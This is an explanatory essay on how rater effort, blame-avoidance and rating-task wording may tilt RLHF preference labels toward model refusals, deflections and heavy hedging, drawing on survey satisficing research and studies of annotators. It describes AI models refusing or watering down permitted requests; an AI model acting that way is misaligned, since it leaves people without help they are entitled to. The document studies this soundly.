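# How rater effort and task design push preference labels toward safe non-answers

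## Preference labels, safe non-answers and the claim to be tested

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude. People compare pairs of replies and say which is better, and the developer trains the model to produce more replies of the kind they chose. One worry is that these raters, who work for pay, sometimes by the task, will favor replies that decline to answer, because such replies may be quicker to judge and feel safer to approve than replies full of claims that need checking. If enough raters do this, the model learns to decline. The worry is plausible but hard to test as it stands, because it combines several claims about raters, the task and training.

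### How a preference label comes about

A preference label is one person's recorded judgement of which of two responses to the same prompt is better on a stated criterion, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or overall quality. The prompt is the message the model has to answer. The person who gives the label, called a rater, is paid to do so, unlike a user, who judges answers to their own question.

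*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected such labels. Raters from the crowd-work sites Mechanical Turk and Upwork typed a message to a model, asking for help with anything that text could handle. They then saw two responses, which might come from one model or from two. They picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from that response with a new message and a new pair. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. In separate sessions, raters tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and picked the more harmful response, so the other one counted as better. Anthropic mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It told them that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect much fact-checking.

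Raters also marked how strongly they preferred their choice. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference and treated every other one as a win of equal weight. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes their scale as having eight points, with no middle value for a tie, and compares it with a five-point scale that has one. Lambert also notes that the chosen response need not be correct, since it only has to beat the other one, and both may be wrong. A refusal can therefore win against a terrible answer without being a good response.

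Other developers buy labels from vendors, whose raters work from long instruction documents, and the person who labels a pair may not have written the prompt. This could matter a good deal for non-answers, because someone whose own question goes unanswered has a reason to be annoyed, unlike a stranger reading the exchange.

In the standard method, developers first use the labels to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. The reward model then scores new responses from the chat model, and further training pushes the chat model toward responses that score well. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists the assumptions behind this method: that the rater has a preference at all, that the task captures it, and that pooling the labels recovers the truth where raters disagree. Developers still use human labels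 to train new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Sonnet 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers. AI systems also supply preference labels, and according to Lambert, the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown.

### Five ways of withholding an answer

A non-answer is a model response that withholds what the person asked for by refusing, deflecting, or hedging until nothing usable remains. Suppose someone writes, "I've lost the key to my own filing cabinet. How can I get it open?" A full answer would tell the owner to look for the code stamped on the face of the lock, explain how to order a key cut to that code, and describe how to open the lock without a key in the meantime. The table gives five replies that fall short of a full answer.

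| Kind | Invented reply to the cabinet's owner |
|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "I can't help with that." |
| Explained refusal | "I can't help with that, because instructions for opening locks could help a thief." |
| Deflection | "Losing a key is so frustrating! Many people leave a spare with a neighbour. Labelling your keys helps too." |
| Heavy hedging | "It may be possible, depending on the cabinet, the lock and other factors. Some methods work in some cases, though they may cause damage. Consider seeking advice before you try anything." |
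| Partial compliance | "Most filing cabinets have a simple lock with a row of small sprung plates, which the right key lifts into line. A locksmith can usually open one without harming the cabinet." |

Four of these kinds follow, loosely, the list that Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, drew up for a study of how users react to refusals. Their list has no place for heavy hedging, which deserves one. Every statement in the hedged reply is true, and the owner can do nothing with any of them. (A caveat or two around a usable answer is another matter; that is still an answer.)

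The deflection gives sound advice on a question nobody asked, without stating a refusal. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sort such responses by what they deliver, not by what the model says it is doing, because a model may declare a refusal and then answer anyway, or promise an answer and not give one. They also separate an alternative that the model only offers ("I could help with something else") from one it carries out immediately. Their rule suits the definition of a non-answer, which depends on what the person asking receives.

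Partial compliance, where a response gives general information but leaves out details that someone could misuse, is harder to classify. Zheng and colleagues counted it as a form of refusal that looks cooperative and never openly refuses. Li and colleagues keep a separate class for responses that deliver a recognisable part of what the user requested. At least one developer, OpenAI, now aims for partial compliance. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how it trained models to replace flat refusals with safe redirections and partial answers that nobody could use to cause harm. In the cabinet example, a partial answer is enough for an owner who only wanted to know whether to ring a locksmith, but not for one who wanted to open the cabinet that afternoon. Partial compliance therefore counts as a non-answer only when what remains is of no use to the person asking, and deciding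 that takes judgement.

People disagree about which responses count as refusals. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three annotators sorted model responses to 450 test prompts into refusals and non-refusals, and disagreed on roughly 11% of the responses. The disputed ones asked for clarification, or stated a limitation and then helped in part. Any count of how often raters favour non-answers will depend on how non-answers are defined.

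### Refusals that are right

The two refusals in the table rest on an ethical worry, stated or not. A model may also decline because it lacks the means, as when a text-only model is asked for a drawing. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) use this split to organize 16 categories of refusal. The "should not" categories include illegality, privacy and hazardous information. The "cannot" categories cover missing skills, missing information, requests that make no sense, and formats the model cannot handle. They point out that the two sides overlap, since a user may ask a text-only model for an obscene picture. Li and colleagues further divide ethical refusals into those that cite the developer's rules and those that call the request itself wrong.

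Raters may favour ethical refusals and "I don't know" answers for different reasons. Fear of approving something dangerous can only push them toward ethical refusals, whereas a wish to finish quickly could push them toward either kind equally.

Some refusals are correct. A refusal is a fault only when it is needless, meaning that the developer's own policy would allow the request. In its Model Spec, the published rules for its models' behaviour, OpenAI (2025) tells models to follow instructions except in certain categories that "require refusal or safe completion". The equivalent document for Claude, Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), lists faults that include refusing a reasonable request by citing very unlikely harms, giving a wishy-washy response when caution isn't needed, and doing a watered-down version of a task without saying so. The requests it lists for Claude to decline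 include those whose answers would give real help to people trying to cause mass deaths, even when the particular user probably has a legitimate purpose. The explained refusal to the cabinet's owner looks like a clear case of citing unlikely harms.

A non-answer can also be the correct choice when it is the honest response. Bai and colleagues reproduce a test item in which a person asks how US presidential elections work. One response apologises, admits ignorance and suggests a web search. The other explains the Electoral College fluently but gives the wrong number of electors. The test's writers marked the admission of ignorance as better, and a rater who agreed would not have been mistaken.

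A large number of labels favouring refusals therefore does not show that anything has gone wrong. Evidence of a problem would be labels in which the non-answer won but should have lost, and identifying those requires a standard for when a non-answer should lose. Von Recum and colleagues declined to supply one, because views on which refusals are proper vary with culture, law and personal conviction. The developer's written policy offers a rougher standard, although it changes from one edition to the next.

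### When the rater gives no answer

Raters can also abstain, by skipping a pair, marking a tie, ticking "unsure" or rejecting both responses. Rater abstention is different from a non-answer by the model, but the two are easy to confuse because the best-developed research on avoiding questions is about human respondents. Survey researchers have spent decades studying respondents who have no opinion, and what changes when a questionnaire offers them an "I don't know" option. Ghafouri and colleagues apply that research to raters, who may also give a judgement because the task demands one.

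The parallel with surveys is imperfect, because a respondent who ticks "I don't know" expresses no view, while a rater who picks "I can't help with that" over a response containing a page of instructions records a preference for the refusal, which goes into the training data. The closest equivalent to the "I don't know" box is the tie button. Survey findings therefore bear fairly directly on whether raters avoid effort, but only by analogy on whether avoiding effort makes them favour a model's refusal.

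The interface also affects what a rater with no opinion can do. On a five-point scale, the rater can choose the middle. The scale in Bai and colleagues' project had no midpoint, so raters had to choose a side. They could still in effect abstain by choosing the weakest preference, because the researchers left those comparisons out.

### The claim as five premises

Taken apart, the worry about raters and non-answers comes to this:

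1. A non-answer takes less work to judge than an answer does.
2. Raters save work when they can.
3. Saving work tips raters toward the non-answer.
4. Approving a non-answer also feels safer to the rater than approving an answer.
5. Training turns the resulting tilt in the labels into model behaviour.

Premise 1 needs a qualification, because a refusal saves effort only for a rater who picks it without looking closely at the other response. "I can't help with that" takes a second to read and contains no fact to check, while the full answer about the lock contains several. But raters judge pairs. To know that the refusal is better, a rater has to know that the answer is bad or that the policy forbids it, and finding out either takes work. In the Electoral College item, for example, the rater has to know how many electors there are.

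Survey researchers call the habit in premise 2 satisficing, which means settling for a good enough response to save the effort of finding the best one. Even if raters do this constantly, premise 3 doesn't follow, and it is the step most easily taken for granted. A rater in a hurry can pick the longer response, the more confident one, or whichever is on the left. Picking an unread answer takes no more effort than picking a refusal. Clicking at random would make the labels noisy without biasing them in any direction. The claim holds only if the shortcut raters actually use leads them to the non-answer.

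Premise 4 does not depend on raters being lazy. A diligent rater might read every word, think the answer better, and still choose the refusal for fear of having approved something dangerous. This is a defensive choice, meaning the rater picks the option least likely to bring them blame. The strength of this motive presumably depends on who checks the raters' work and what they look for. Bai and colleagues mainly spot-checked their raters' writing and did not screen raters by the responses they chose, so those raters would have had little to fear from any single label.

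Preference labels could tilt toward safe non-answers through rater effort, which requires premises 1, 2 and 3 together, or through blame, which requires only premise 4. In either case, the tilt harms users only if premise 5 holds. Errors in both directions tend to cancel over tens of thousands of labels, but a consistent tilt does not. Studies of raters can't show how much of a small tilt reaches the finished model, because that depends on training.

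A rival explanation is that the raters did nothing wrong, and the question they were asked made the non-answer the right choice. A careful rater asked which response to the cabinet's owner is less harmful will pick "I can't help with that" over any instructions for opening a lock, but will pick the instructions if asked which is more helpful. Bai and colleagues warned that too much weight on avoiding harm can produce "safe" responses that fail to address what the person needs. This problem arises however hard the raters work, so paying them to take more time won't fix it if the question favors refusing.

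A contrary view holds that preference labels favor answering, perhaps even where the model should have declined, because people dislike non-answers and rate them lower when they can. This seems most likely when raters write their own prompts, since their position is then close to a user's.

These accounts predict different things. If effort drives the choice, non-answers should win more often when the competing answer is longer or harder to check, and when raters have less time. If fear of blame drives it, non-answers should win more often on sensitive subjects and under stricter supervision. If the wording of the rating question drives it, changing that wording should change which response wins, among careful raters as much as careless ones. If people dislike non-answers, a needless refusal should lose to a decent answer whenever the criterion is overall quality. More than one of these accounts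 could be true, in different projects or even within a single dataset.

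## What survey research found about satisficing and "no opinion" options

The claim that raters save work when they can has more evidence from outside AI than the other four premises. Survey respondents, like raters, answer a long series of questions that someone else chose, often with nothing at stake in any single answer. Herbert Simon introduced satisficing in 1956, and Krosnick and Alwin (1987) brought it into survey research in *Satisficing*, using data from the 1980 General Social Survey of American adults.

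### The work of answering a question

According to *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988), a person answers an attitude question in four steps: interpreting the question, retrieving relevant beliefs and feelings, forming a judgement from them, and turning that judgement into one of the answers offered. This can take a lot of work. Suppose an interviewer asks whether the government should spend more on museums, less, or about the same. The respondent has to decide what counts as a museum, remember a few visits and perhaps a news story about closures, weigh museums against other uses of the money, and match the resulting opinion to one of the three options.

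Krosnick (1991), in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures*, proposed that when a question demands this much thought, some respondents satisfice, either weakly or strongly. In weak satisficing, they go through all four steps carelessly, perhaps stopping after remembering a single museum visit. In strong satisficing, they don't search their memory or form a judgement at all, and look for an answer that will seem acceptable. Krosnick listed six forms of satisficing.

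| Form | Strength | What the museum respondent does |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the first acceptable option | Weak | Hears "more", finds it reasonable and stops listening |
| Agreeing with an assertion | Weak | Says yes to "Museums deserve more money" |
| Endorsing the status quo | Strong | Says "about the same" without thinking about spending |
| Failing to tell things apart | Strong | Gives museums, libraries and parks four out of five each |
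| Saying "don't know" | Strong | Says it, though a minute's thought would have produced an opinion |
| Choosing at random | Strong | Flips a mental coin |

Endorsing the status quo and saying "don't know" most resemble a rater choosing a refusal, since both let the respondent avoid backing anything new. The other four forms of satisficing don't particularly favor caution. For example, a respondent who takes the first acceptable option will take a bold one if it comes first.

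Krosnick named three conditions that make satisficing more likely: a hard task, low ability and low motivation. All three can arise in labelling, for instance when a rater with no training in chemistry compares two long answers about solvents at the end of a shift. Krosnick expected the conditions to multiply rather than simply add up, and expressed this as a ratio:

likelihood of satisficing = a₁ (task difficulty) ÷ [a₂ (ability) × a₃ (motivation)]

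The letters a₁, a₂ and a₃ stand for weights. If all the weights are one and a respondent has an ability of 2 and a motivation of 2, raising the difficulty from 1 to 2 raises the result from 0.25 to 0.5. If the same respondent gets bored and motivation falls to 1, the same rise in difficulty raises the result from 0.5 to 1, twice as large an increase. Motivation has no standard unit, so the formula is more useful as a rough description of how the conditions interact than as a way to calculate results.

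The evidence for the theory is decent but patchy. *Satisficing in Surveys* (Roberts, Gilbert and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 141 journal articles published between 1987 and 2015. Task difficulty significantly affected answer quality in 58 of the 78 articles that examined it, motivation in 39 of 57, and ability in 39 of 64. There was less support for the multiplying effect, since only half of the 64 articles that looked at more than one of the conditions reported any significant interaction between them.

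Support for the theory also varied by form of satisficing. Of the 38 articles that examined "don't know" answers, 24 reported an effect in the direction the theory predicts and eight reported the opposite effect. For agreeing with assertions, the count was eight to six, which is hardly any support. Only one of the 141 articles examined endorsing the status quo, so there is very little survey evidence for the argument that a refusal is the rater's equivalent of that behavior.

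These counts probably overstate the support for the theory. Most researchers infer satisficing from patterns in the answers rather than observing it directly. Roberts and colleagues found that when a prediction fails, researchers usually conclude that their respondents weren't satisficing and rarely conclude that the theory is wrong. Journals may also be less willing to publish null results.

### What a "don't know" box attracts

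Survey designers disagreed for a long time about what offering a no-opinion option does. Many experienced researchers thought it relieved the pressure on people without an opinion to invent one, so data collected without it should be worse because it would include made-up answers. Satisficing theory suggests instead that the option encourages people who have an opinion, or could easily form one, to avoid the effort of reporting it. If so, leaving the option out should recover real opinions without harming the data.

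Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, tested these predictions with nine experiments in three household surveys, conducted face to face and by telephone around 1990. The "no opinion" option appealed most to respondents with the least education, which the researchers used as a measure of cognitive skill, and to those who put little effort into answering. People also chose it more often late in the interview than early, and more often when they answered in secret than aloud.

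The researchers then tested whether answers got worse without the no-opinion option. They measured whether people answered consistently over time and whether answers responded to a deliberate change in the question. If the option had been filtering out people with no opinion to report, removing it should have added guesses, which vary between interviews and don't depend on what the question says. Neither measure declined. The researchers concluded that a no-opinion option may not improve data and may keep surveys from recording some meaningful opinions.

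The result on quality is stronger evidence than the pattern of who chose the "no opinion" option, because that pattern fits both satisficing and a real lack of opinion. People with less education may satisfice more, but they may also have fewer opinions to report on many subjects. Secrecy spares respondents embarrassment whether they are being lazy or admitting that they really don't know. The result for questions late in the interview is better evidence of satisficing, since fatigue is a more likely cause than respondents having fewer opinions on those questions.

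The study led many survey organisations to stop offering a "don't know" option, or to feel justified in never having offered one. The view that the option mainly encourages satisficing became conventional wisdom.

Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested that idea again with an online survey. They recruited 4,810 American adults through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and asked whether they supported or opposed eight policies, including vaccine mandates and the federal estate tax. Only a random half saw a "don't know" option beneath "support" and "oppose". The researchers told everyone at the start that they could skip any question.

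When the survey had no "don't know" option, people left a question unanswered 10 times out of 19,240 (0.05%). When it had one, they chose it or skipped the question 2,868 times out of 19,240 (15%). That share was 38.5% for the estate tax, 20% for capital gains tax, and between about 6% and 13% for the rest. Respondents who got at most one of five factual questions about politics right were roughly twice as likely to choose "don't know" as those who got four or five right.

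People may choose "don't know" out of laziness or ignorance. To separate the two, Elkjær and Wlezien compared the ratio of support to opposition with and without that option. If the people who choose it hold much the same views as everyone else and merely want to save effort, the ratio should stay the same. If they have no views, they should answer at random when forced to choose, which would pull the result toward an even split.

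Across the whole sample, offering a "don't know" option moved the balance of opinion an average of about one percentage point away from an even split, too little to distinguish from chance. Among the least informed respondents, however, some shifts were large. They split almost evenly over whether to keep the estate tax when the option was absent, but only 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep it when the option was offered, a difference of ten points. The option also moved their answers away from an even split by 7.2 points on abortion and 5.6 on an infrastructure bill, while well-informed respondents hardly changed on these questions. One respondent, who had said "don't know" about the estate tax and was later asked the same question without that option, wrote to complain that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

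On capital gains tax, border security and vaccine mandates, the least informed respondents did not move in the predicted direction. Elkjær and Wlezien suggest that these people may have been satisficing or answering from a rule of thumb. They also found that people who had the "no opinion" option and didn't use it felt surer of their answers, by 0.2 standard deviations on average and 0.6 on the estate tax. They treat this as a sign that the option removes non-opinions, but it could also result from removing people with weak but real opinions who couldn't be bothered to report them.

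Together, the two studies suggest that offering "don't know" mostly reduces the number of usable answers when the subject is familiar and respondents know something about it. Many of the people who choose it on obscure subjects, however, really don't know. A rater comparing two responses about tax law is probably more like the estate tax respondents than like people with a settled view on abortion.

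### Answers that hide a "don't know"

People can also hide that they don't know by giving an answer that looks like an opinion. Sturgis and colleagues studied this in *Middle alternatives revisited* (2008), looking at the middle option on five-point scales, such as "neither agree nor disagree". Interviewers asked each of 3,113 people in Britain one of three questions, about the performance of the European Commission, the importance of nanotechnology, or whether the advantages of genetically modified food outweigh its dangers. Whenever someone chose the middle option, the interviewer asked whether they had an opinion that was right in the middle or didn't really have one.

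Most people who gave a middle answer had no opinion. After the researchers also sorted the people who gave some other reason, those without an opinion made up 69% of middle answers on genetically modified food, 79% on the Commission and 84% on nanotechnology. Only 13% to 26% of them reflected a view that was actually in the middle.

People who chose the middle option when they had no opinion reported more interest in politics or science than people who openly said "don't know", although on nanotechnology the difference fell just short of significance. This makes laziness a less likely explanation, because people who were saving effort should have been less interested. Sturgis and colleagues think that people who feel they ought to have a view choose the middle to save face, because it looks like an answer and doesn't require them to admit ignorance.

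The researchers also tested whether people chose the middle simply because "don't know" wasn't printed on the card the interviewer showed them. They repeated two of the questions with a new sample of 2,084 people and printed "don't know" on half the cards. This raised the rate of "don't know" answers about the European Commission by seven points, but people chose the middle just as often as before. A "don't know" option doesn't seem to help much when people are embarrassed to use it. The three subjects were deliberately obscure, so hidden "don't knows" are probably less common on subjects that people discuss every day.

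Respondents have less reason to be embarrassed when no interviewer is present. Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys*, asked 1,288 people in Germany whether their opinion of various organisations was mostly positive or mostly negative. Six of the organisations did not exist. Half the respondents saw a "don't know" option. The others could decline only by clicking "continue" without answering, and the researchers did not tell them this.

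Many people gave opinions on made-up items when they had no "no opinion" option. About 85% gave an opinion on the Environmental Court, and 40% gave one on the Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation. Adding the option reduced these figures to about 63% and 7%. Across all six made-up items, it made people 35 to 39 percentage points less likely to give an opinion.

Andersen and colleagues wanted to know whether these people were answering at random or honestly trying to work out what the organisation might be. Earlier work had favoured the second explanation. In 1980, Schuman and Presser found that nearly two-thirds of the people who gave an opinion on a fictitious "Agricultural Trade Act" supported it, and they argued that random answers would have split evenly. Andersen and colleagues compared response times, reasoning that an honest attempt takes longer. They found that faster answers were more likely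 to be made-up opinions. For each second people spent beyond their own average, they were about one percentage point less likely to give a made-up opinion. People who were generally a second slower were three or four points less likely to give one.

Names still affected the answers. People gave far more opinions about an Environmental Court, which sounds like a good thing, than about a foundation named after somebody they had never heard of. Andersen and colleagues conclude that respondents read the name and react to it, but very quickly. This counts as weak satisficing, and the reaction is not random because it depends on what the name suggests.

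The timing evidence is fairly thin. Typical answers took about three seconds, so there were few slow ones to analyse, and in part of the analysis made-up opinions became more common again among the slowest respondents. Speed is also a rough sign of effort here. Someone who wants to decline but sees only "positive" and "negative" may spend an extra second looking for another option, which would make honest respondents slower even if they weren't thinking harder about the organisation. The effect of the "don't know" option is much larger and doesn't depend on timing.

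Krosnick lists "don't know" as a way of saving effort, but the German respondents seem to have saved effort by giving an opinion. Andersen and colleagues suggest that people may do this because they expect "don't know" to lead to more questions and see an ordinary answer as the quickest way through. Which answer a respondent gives to save effort depends on how much work they expect each one to involve.

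### When one answer brings more questions

Researchers use the term motivated misreporting for false answers that respondents give to avoid further questions. Many surveys use filter questions, which decide whether follow-up questions apply. An interviewer might ask whether someone bought a coat last month and, if they say yes, ask what it cost, where they bought it and who it was for. The interviewer then asks about shoes and furniture in the same way. By the time the interviewer reaches furniture, the respondent has learned that saying no avoids three more questions.

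To test whether people say no to avoid follow-up questions, researchers compare two ways of ordering the same questions. In one, the follow-ups come straight after each yes. In the other, the interviewer asks all the filter questions first, so respondents answer them before learning that a yes leads to more questions. Kreuter and colleagues (2011) found that people say yes more often when the filter questions are grouped. Because grouping might instead encourage people to say yes too often, Eckman and colleagues (2014) checked answers against administrative records. They found that the grouped order gave more accurate answers, but also that the problem doesn't always occur. Tourangeau and colleagues (2012) saw similar avoidance in screening interviews, where certain answers qualify a household for a longer survey.

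This differs from satisficing as Krosnick described it. The respondent who denies buying a coat has understood the question and remembers the coat, so the denial saves only the work that would have followed, not the thinking needed to answer.

This is the survey finding that researchers have most clearly reproduced with people who label data. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied annotators who checked labels suggested by an AI system. In some conditions they only had to say whether a label was wrong, and in others they also had to supply the right one. They corrected fewer labels when they had to supply a replacement, which made agreeing with the AI less work than correcting it.

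For preference labels, the direction of the effect would depend on the form that raters fill in, regardless of how they feel about refusals. If a developer requires a written justification whenever a rater approves a response on a sensitive subject, choosing "I can't help with that" saves a paragraph of typing, and raters will soon learn this. If the developer instead requires a justification for every refusal that wins, raters have a reason to avoid refusals. Requiring one for every choice adds work without making either response easier to choose.

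### From respondents to raters

Some of these findings apply to raters with little adjustment. People who answer long series of questions for others cut corners, more so when the task is hard and they don't care about it, and being paid to compare chatbot responses wouldn't obviously prevent this. If anything, raters have more opportunity to learn which answers save time, since they may use the same form for months, while a survey respondent sees a questionnaire once.

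The findings on how people avoid answering also apply to ties and skips. Sturgis and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt that every tie means the two responses were equally good, since some will come from raters who couldn't tell and preferred not to say so. It is less clear how raters would treat a skip button that nobody draws attention to. American respondents almost never skipped a policy question, but between 15% and 61% of the Germans who had no "don't know" option skipped when asked about an invented organisation. Apparently people will skip without being told they can if they have nothing at all to say about the question.

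A rater who picks a refusal has still answered the question, so the findings apply to refusals themselves only if raters choose them to avoid judging the other response. But the German study shows that people in a hurry may also go by a quick impression, and a fluent page of instructions could make a better impression than a one-line refusal. The surveys can't show which of these happens, because respondents weren't choosing between a text and a refusal to write it.

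Without that assumption, survey research gives some reason to expect random noise rather than a bias toward one side. Take 100 pairs in which careful raters would prefer the answer to the refusal 80 times. If 30 of the 100 labels come from raters who can't tell and flip a coin, the answer will win about 71 times, because 80% of 70 is 56 and half of 30 is 15. The refusal will then win about 29 times instead of 20. In another 100 pairs, where careful raters would prefer the refusal 80 times, the same guessing lowers its wins to about 71. Guessing therefore makes good and bad refusals harder to tell apart. It would create a bias only if uncertain raters tended to guess in one direction. On some of Elkjær and Wlezien's questions, the least informed people did not drift toward an even split, which suggests that this can happen when a rule of thumb is available.

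The advice to leave out the no-opinion option does not transfer well to labelling. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues were studying attitudes, which most people can produce if pressed a little. A rater often has to judge whether a response is correct or whether the developer's policy permits it, and someone who doesn't know how many presidential electors there are won't find out by trying harder. Factual survey questions are a closer comparison, and Elkjær and Wlezien cite Luskin and Bullock (2011), who found that "don't know" answers to such questions usually reflect a real lack of knowledge. Removing the option from a labelling task could therefore replace honest admissions of ignorance with guesses, even if removing it did little harm in household surveys.

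In the research on saving face, Sturgis and colleagues' respondents were afraid of looking ignorant. This isn't evidence that approving a refusal feels safer, because a defensive rater is afraid of having approved something harmful. A rater who mainly wants to look knowledgeable might even prefer the detailed answer, since choosing it implies that they understood it.

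## Whether saving effort tips raters toward the non-answer

Studies of people who rate and label text give more direct evidence than surveys do on whether saving effort leads raters to choose refusals.

### Spotting a refusal and judging one

People recognise refusals easily. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers mark model responses for ten kinds of error, including needless refusals and factual mistakes. Agreement between workers who marked the same responses was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual mistakes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers attribute the gap to some errors being harder or more subjective to judge, and note that checking facts takes far more effort than spotting a refusal.

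Sorting refusals from answers is also quick. Six of the researchers who built *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, each labeled about 584 responses as refusals or compliance in roughly two hours, or 12 seconds per response. A second batch, with reworded requests, took them about five hours, or 31 seconds per response. They were experts and saw eight responses to each request in a row, so an ordinary rater would probably be slower.

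In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), three people read 500 responses that an AI judge had classed as refusals. They agreed almost perfectly with one another, and by majority vote they found a substantive answer in 136 (27%). A rater who stops reading at an apology may therefore miss the answer after it.

Deciding whether the model should have refused is much harder than noticing that it did. Hosking and colleagues used requests to summarise news articles, describe products and explain how to do things. Almost any refusal of such a request is needless, so the workers only had to notice it. When a request is on a sensitive subject, a refusal may be justified. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 requests from 0 to 100, and deliberately included many borderline ones. Raters disagreed most about requests of middling to high harm. One request that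 divided them was for a list of the objects that the academic literature most often records in self-harm incidents. This disagreement suggests that a rater can't settle such cases at a glance, although it doesn't measure effort directly.

A refusal can therefore be harder to judge than an answer. Suppose someone asks how long a common painkiller stays in the body, and one response gives the figure while the other declines. The rater can look up the figure in a minute. To decide whether the refusal was needed, they have to find the relevant part of the developer's instructions and perhaps guess why the person asked. So premise 1, that a non-answer takes less work to judge, is often false for careful raters.

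### What raters leave unread

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence that raters save work while comparing responses. The researchers recruited 300 people through Prolific and gave them pairs of responses from the "helpful" part of the Anthropic labels that Bai and colleagues collected. The text was blurry until the rater moved the mouse over it, which let the researchers record what each person read and for how long. The resulting dataset, PreferRead, covers 1,000 pairs, each judged by three raters.

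Raters often chose before they had finished reading. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the response they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose, and skipped more toward the end of a response. About half the time they reread something, most often the response they chose. The researchers suggest that raters recognise the worse response early and don't bother to finish it.

Raters who read less weren't more likely to disagree. Pairs of raters who agreed had lingered on 58% of the words, and pairs who disagreed had lingered on 57%. This is only partly reassuring, because raters who all stop halfway through an answer can agree with one another and miss the same mistake at the end.

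It isn't obvious how this habit would affect a choice between a refusal and a long answer. A rater who reads only the first half of the answer may miss a false or dangerous detail later on, and so approve an answer that should have lost. A rater who prefers the refusal from the start may also leave the answer unfinished, but then the preference causes the skipping. PreferRead can't separate these possibilities, because it measured how much people read without varying it and did not record which responses were refusals. It also left out the "harmless" pairs, which contain most of the sensitive requests raters see.

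Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, looked for signs of low effort in a different job. They paid 73 workers on Mechanical Turk to read short Wikipedia passages and write difficult multiple-choice questions about them, and collected 1,225 questions. They then measured six habits that might indicate a shortcut:

- spending little time
- writing little
- listing the correct answer first
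- taking the answer from the first or last sentence of the passage
- reusing the same wording from question to question
- copying text from the passage.

Several of these habits correlated moderately with workers' scores on cognitive reflection tests, which are made up of puzzles whose most tempting answer is wrong.

The workers did not all take the same shortcuts. For each of six habits, the researchers picked out the quarter of workers who showed it most strongly. Of all workers, 68% appeared in at least one of these groups and 14% in at least four. If workers differed only in how lazy they were, the same 25% would fill all six groups. If the habits were unrelated, about 82% would appear in at least one group and 4% in four or more. The real figures fall in between, so knowing that a worker takes shortcuts only roughly predicts which ones.

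Workers did not take more shortcuts when passages were longer, or when they had already written more questions. This is some evidence against Krosnick's theory of satisficing, which predicts more shortcuts when a task is hard or people are tired. However, length is a crude measure of difficulty, and the researchers asked workers to write no more than 32 questions each, which may be too few to tire them.

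The shortcuts affected the data. Malaviya and colleagues trained a model on questions from the third of workers who showed the strongest overall signs of taking shortcuts, and it answered 83.4% of the remaining questions correctly. Models trained on the same number of questions from randomly chosen workers averaged 86.9%.

Premise 2, that raters save work when they can, is well supported, but saving work doesn't necessarily make labels worse. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising attorneys assessed AI-written legal documents of three intended quality levels. Attorneys who compared two documents identified the better one 66.9% of the time. Scoring documents against a detailed list of criteria put the better one ahead only 54.2% of the time and took more than twice as long.

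### How the direction depends on the shortcut

A simple model separates how often raters take shortcuts from where the shortcuts lead. Suppose that a rater comparing refusals with answers takes a shortcut on a share λ (lambda) of the pairs and judges the rest properly. The shortcut picks the refusal with probability h, and proper judgement picks it with probability q. The overall chance that the refusal wins is then

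P(refusal) = (1 − λ)q + λh

Suppose most of the refusals in a batch are needless, so a careful rater would pick the refusal 20% of the time (q = 0.2), and raters take a shortcut on 30% of pairs (λ = 0.3). If their shortcut is to pick whichever response contains nothing to check, it might favor the refusal 90% of the time (h = 0.9). The refusal then wins 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41 of the time, about twice as often as it should. If raters take shortcuts just as often but pick the longer response, h might be 0.1, and the refusal wins 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17 of the time, slightly less often than it should.

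Subtracting q from both sides gives the size of the error:

P(refusal) − q = λ(h − q)

Laziness, λ, only scales the error. The direction of the error depends on whether raters who take the shortcut pick refusals more or less often than they would after careful judgement, so we can't predict from laziness alone whether the labels will favor refusals.

The same shortcuts have different effects when most refusals are correct. The table keeps λ at 0.3 and adds a second batch in which careful raters would pick the refusal 80% of the time.

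| Shortcut | Refusals chosen when careful raters choose 20% | Refusals chosen when careful raters choose 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the response with nothing to check (h = 0.9) | 41% | 83% |
| Flip a coin (h = 0.5) | 29% | 71% |
| Pick the longer response (h = 0.1) | 17% | 59% |

Picking the longer response hardly matters in the first batch, but in the second it makes correct refusals lose more than a quarter of the comparisons they would otherwise win. Raters who save effort this way would teach a model to answer requests it should decline, which is the opposite of the original worry that they would favor non-answers.

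The earlier prediction that refusals should win more often against long answers if effort drives the choice holds in the model only if the raters' shortcut favours refusals. Long answers probably do lead to more shortcuts. But when λ rises from 0.3 to 0.6 in the first batch, the refusals' win rate rises from 41% to 62% if the shortcut is to pick the response with nothing to check, and falls from 17% to 14% if it is to pick the longer response.

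Researchers can't detect a shortcut by counting how often refusals win, because careful raters who really prefer the refusal in 41% of pairs produce the same total as the lazy raters in the table's top row. To tell the two groups apart, researchers need either a trusted judgement of each pair or a way to change how hard the raters work.

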